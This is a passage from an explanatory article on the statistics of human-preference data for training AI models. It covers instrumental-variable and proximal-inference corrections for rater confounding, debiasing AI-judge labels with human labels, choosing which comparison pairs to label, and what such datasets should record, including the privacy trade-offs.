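Each queue gives its own no-assumption bounds, and the true win rate must lie within both ranges because both queues contain the same kinds of rater. Suppose half the raters go to queue A, where the pair appears in all of the experts' sessions and 40% of the others'. The other half go to queue B, where the pair appears in 60% of the experts' sessions and none of the others'. The pooled log is the same as before, with the pair in half of the sessions and an observed win rate of 0.78.

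In queue A, raters see the pair and choose the technical answer in 51% of all sessions, and the pair is missing from 30%. The true win rate is therefore between 0.51 and 0.81. Queue B's range, 0.27 to 0.97, doesn't narrow this. The developer can now prove that the technical answer has a majority without choosing Γ. With the pooled log, the same conclusion required Γ to be below 3.55.

These are the simplest instrumental-variable bounds, and sharper formulas can sometimes narrow them. But an instrument that barely changes which responses people see adds little information, and any exact wording appears too rarely for the method to help. The method works better for broad kinds of response, such as technical and plain answers.

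A randomly assigned model version could be an instrument for the effect of technical language if one version uses more of it. But the versions probably also differ in accuracy or speed, which would violate the third condition. A developer who only wants to compare the versions doesn't need an instrument, because random assignment already makes that comparison an experiment.

*Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* tested policies learned from such bounds in simulations with three treatments and a three-level instrument. The bounds widened as confounding grew but stayed valid, because they hold for any strength of confounding. Ordinary outcome prediction could outperform these policies only when confounding was weak or absent.

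In the simulations, policies learned from bounds came close to the best possible policy when the instrument was strong, but did no better than an uninformed baseline when it had no effect. With three instrument levels, performance fell sharply when there were four treatments and collapsed when there were six. Three levels can produce at most three different patterns of treatment, which is too few to narrow the bounds for every option. A chatbot with dozens of kinds of answer might therefore need dozens of queues. The simulations used the true probabilities to calculate the bounds, so they don't show how estimation error would affect the results.

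*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes using instruments to stop reward models from favouring features such as length, bullet points and a confident tone. The method is meant to produce a single estimate instead of a range, so it needs further assumptions, for example about how effects vary between people. If the target population does prefer longer answers, the win rate should include that preference.

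### Proxies for the hidden trait

A developer who cannot record raters' expertise may still be able to record things related to it. With two such proxies, the developer can sometimes correct the estimate completely, using a method called proximal causal inference.

Suppose every rater answers a quiz question, which experts get right 80% of the time and others 20%. The log also records whether each rater has a health-related job. Among raters who saw the technical pair, 90% of those with such a job are experts, compared with 60% of the rest. The developer doesn't know any of these percentages but can observe the following:

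| Raters | Correct quiz answers | Choices of the technical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the pair, health-related job | 74% | 84% |
| Saw the pair, other job | 56% | 66% |
| Everyone | 50% | Unknown |

Between the first two groups, quiz results and choices both fall by 18 points. Everyone's quiz results are another 6 points lower, so the missing win rate is 66% − 6 points = 60%, which is correct.

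The calculation replaces unconfoundedness with assumptions about the proxies. Among raters with equal expertise, the quiz result must be unrelated to which pair appears and to the rater's job, and the job must not affect the verdict. The proxies must also satisfy completeness, which means that two mixes of raters that differ in any hidden trait that matters must never produce the same pattern of proxy values.

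A two-answer quiz can meet this condition if there are only two types of rater. It fails if some people know the subject but dislike jargon, because they would pass the quiz but vote like non-experts. More types require proxies with more distinct values, and nobody can confirm from the log how many types there are.

The quiz is cheap, but the developer must also give it to people who never saw the pair. Weak proxies make the estimate unstable. If the two job groups differed by only 2 points on the quiz, a 1-point sampling error in that gap could double the estimated ratio of the choice gap to the quiz gap.

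### Correcting AI labels with human ones

AI judges can label far more pairs than people can, but they may have systematic biases. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, measure the bias on a smaller set of pairs that also have human labels. In its simplest form, their correction is

corrected win rate = AI win rate on all pairs − average of (AI label − human label) on the pairs with both.

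If the human labels cover different responses, the second average needs weights. Xia and colleagues apply the same idea to the DPO loss in a method called debiased DPO. The method helps most when the AI judge is accurate. If the judge disagrees with people on 10% of pairs, their theory suggests that the human labels reduce one part of the error as much as ten times as many labels would without the judge.

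In the main tests of debiased DPO, Xia and colleagues randomly reversed 40% of the labels and restored the originals for a fifth of the pairs. Another test used a small language model as the AI judge and a larger one in place of the human raters. Where a test used several sampling temperatures, the table shows win rates at 0.1. For film reviews, the opponent was the model before preference training; for the other tasks, it was the dataset's own responses.

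| Task | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on all original or stronger-model labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small model as AI judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

Random reversals are easy to correct. They would lower a win rate of 0.78 to 0.556, so the same response would still be preferred overall, whereas a judge biased towards long answers could reverse the ranking. The last row is more realistic, but the larger model both supplied the reference labels and judged the results. GPT-4o-mini supplied the "human" labels for the film reviews.

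The correction removes the difference between AI and human labels, so any bias in the human labels remains in the corrected estimate. If an AI judge gives the technical answer a win rate of 0.70 and representative people give it 0.60, the corrected estimate is 0.60. If the human labels come from the confounded log instead, the method moves the estimate from 0.70 to 0.78, further from the true 0.60. The human labels should therefore come from random assignment. Xia and colleagues assume that these labels are independent, which may be wrong if a few people supply most of them.

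### Choosing which pairs to label

A developer can get more information from a fixed budget by carefully choosing which pairs to label. Frauen and colleagues derived the labelling probabilities that minimise the total variance of a set of model rankings. A pair's probability is higher if people disagree about it, if it strongly affects the rankings or if it is cheap to label. With equal costs and effects on the rankings, a pair with a win rate of 0.50 would get about 3.6 times as many labels as one with a win rate of 0.98. Setting a minimum probability ensures overlap, meaning that every pair has some chance of being labelled.

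In simulations, this design reduced average squared error by 4% to 15% compared with random choice, depending on the ranking method. The margins of error overlapped, so the advantage is uncertain.

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) addresses training instead of ranking. Because generating text costs less than labelling it, the method generates many responses to each prompt and labels only the most informative pairs. The paper reports that this method used labels more efficiently than common alternatives in experiments on film reviews and HH-RLHF.

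Frauen and colleagues assume that labels are missing at random given the recorded context. Han and colleagues draw pairs at random from a distribution they design, so the same condition holds if every selected pair gets a label. In either design, the condition can fail if annotators skip pairs they find difficult or offensive. Frauen and colleagues acknowledge that debiasing can't fix this failure and suggest partial identification instead.

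Neither design controls which rater judges each pair. If a manager sends technical pairs to specialists, this can reintroduce confounding even though the developer chose the pairs at random. Han and colleagues also assume that all raters share one Bradley–Terry reward. When raters differ, the choice of pairs can change which response the fitted reward ranks first, so a design that makes the reward estimate more precise may also change the quantity being estimated.

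### What a dataset should record

A dataset of only labelled comparisons may give the observed win rate μ but not the propensity e, because e also depends on the sessions in which the pair did not appear. An analyst who doesn't know e must use the bounds for very rare pairs. For the expert example with Γ = 4, those bounds are 0.195 to 0.945, compared with 0.488 to 0.863 when e is known to be 0.5.

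| What to record | How it helps |
|---|---|
| A rater identifier | Links labels from the same person and separates stable differences from momentary ones |
| The assignment rule, including any queue | Shows which sessions were randomised and whether an instrument is available |
| The sampling probability of each response, including model choice and filtering | Supplies the true propensity if it covers everything that determined the pair |
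| The full context, including earlier turns, system instructions and memory | Leaves fewer hidden influences on the responses |
| The model and guideline versions | Shows when responses and instructions changed together |
| Skipped, tied and discarded comparisons | Allows bounds on the missing verdicts |

Developers should save the sampling probabilities when they generate the responses. Lin and colleagues used a fine-tuned language model to estimate text probabilities in their experiments, even though random assignment had fixed the true ones, because the frequencies in a finite sample differ from the design by chance. But their guarantee against a bad outcome model holds only if the probabilities are correct, so an inaccurate estimate could bring back bias.

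Recording more data also puts raters' privacy at risk. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend adjusting for the user traits that cause confounding, but those may include health, religion or profession. Full conversations can identify people even without their names, and a permanent rater identifier makes this easier by linking each rater's conversations.

A developer can reduce the risk by using a random identifier for each dataset and restricting access to the full text. Saving only the sampling probabilities and whether memory was on would protect people more, but outside researchers could not check whether the probabilities covered everything that influenced the responses.
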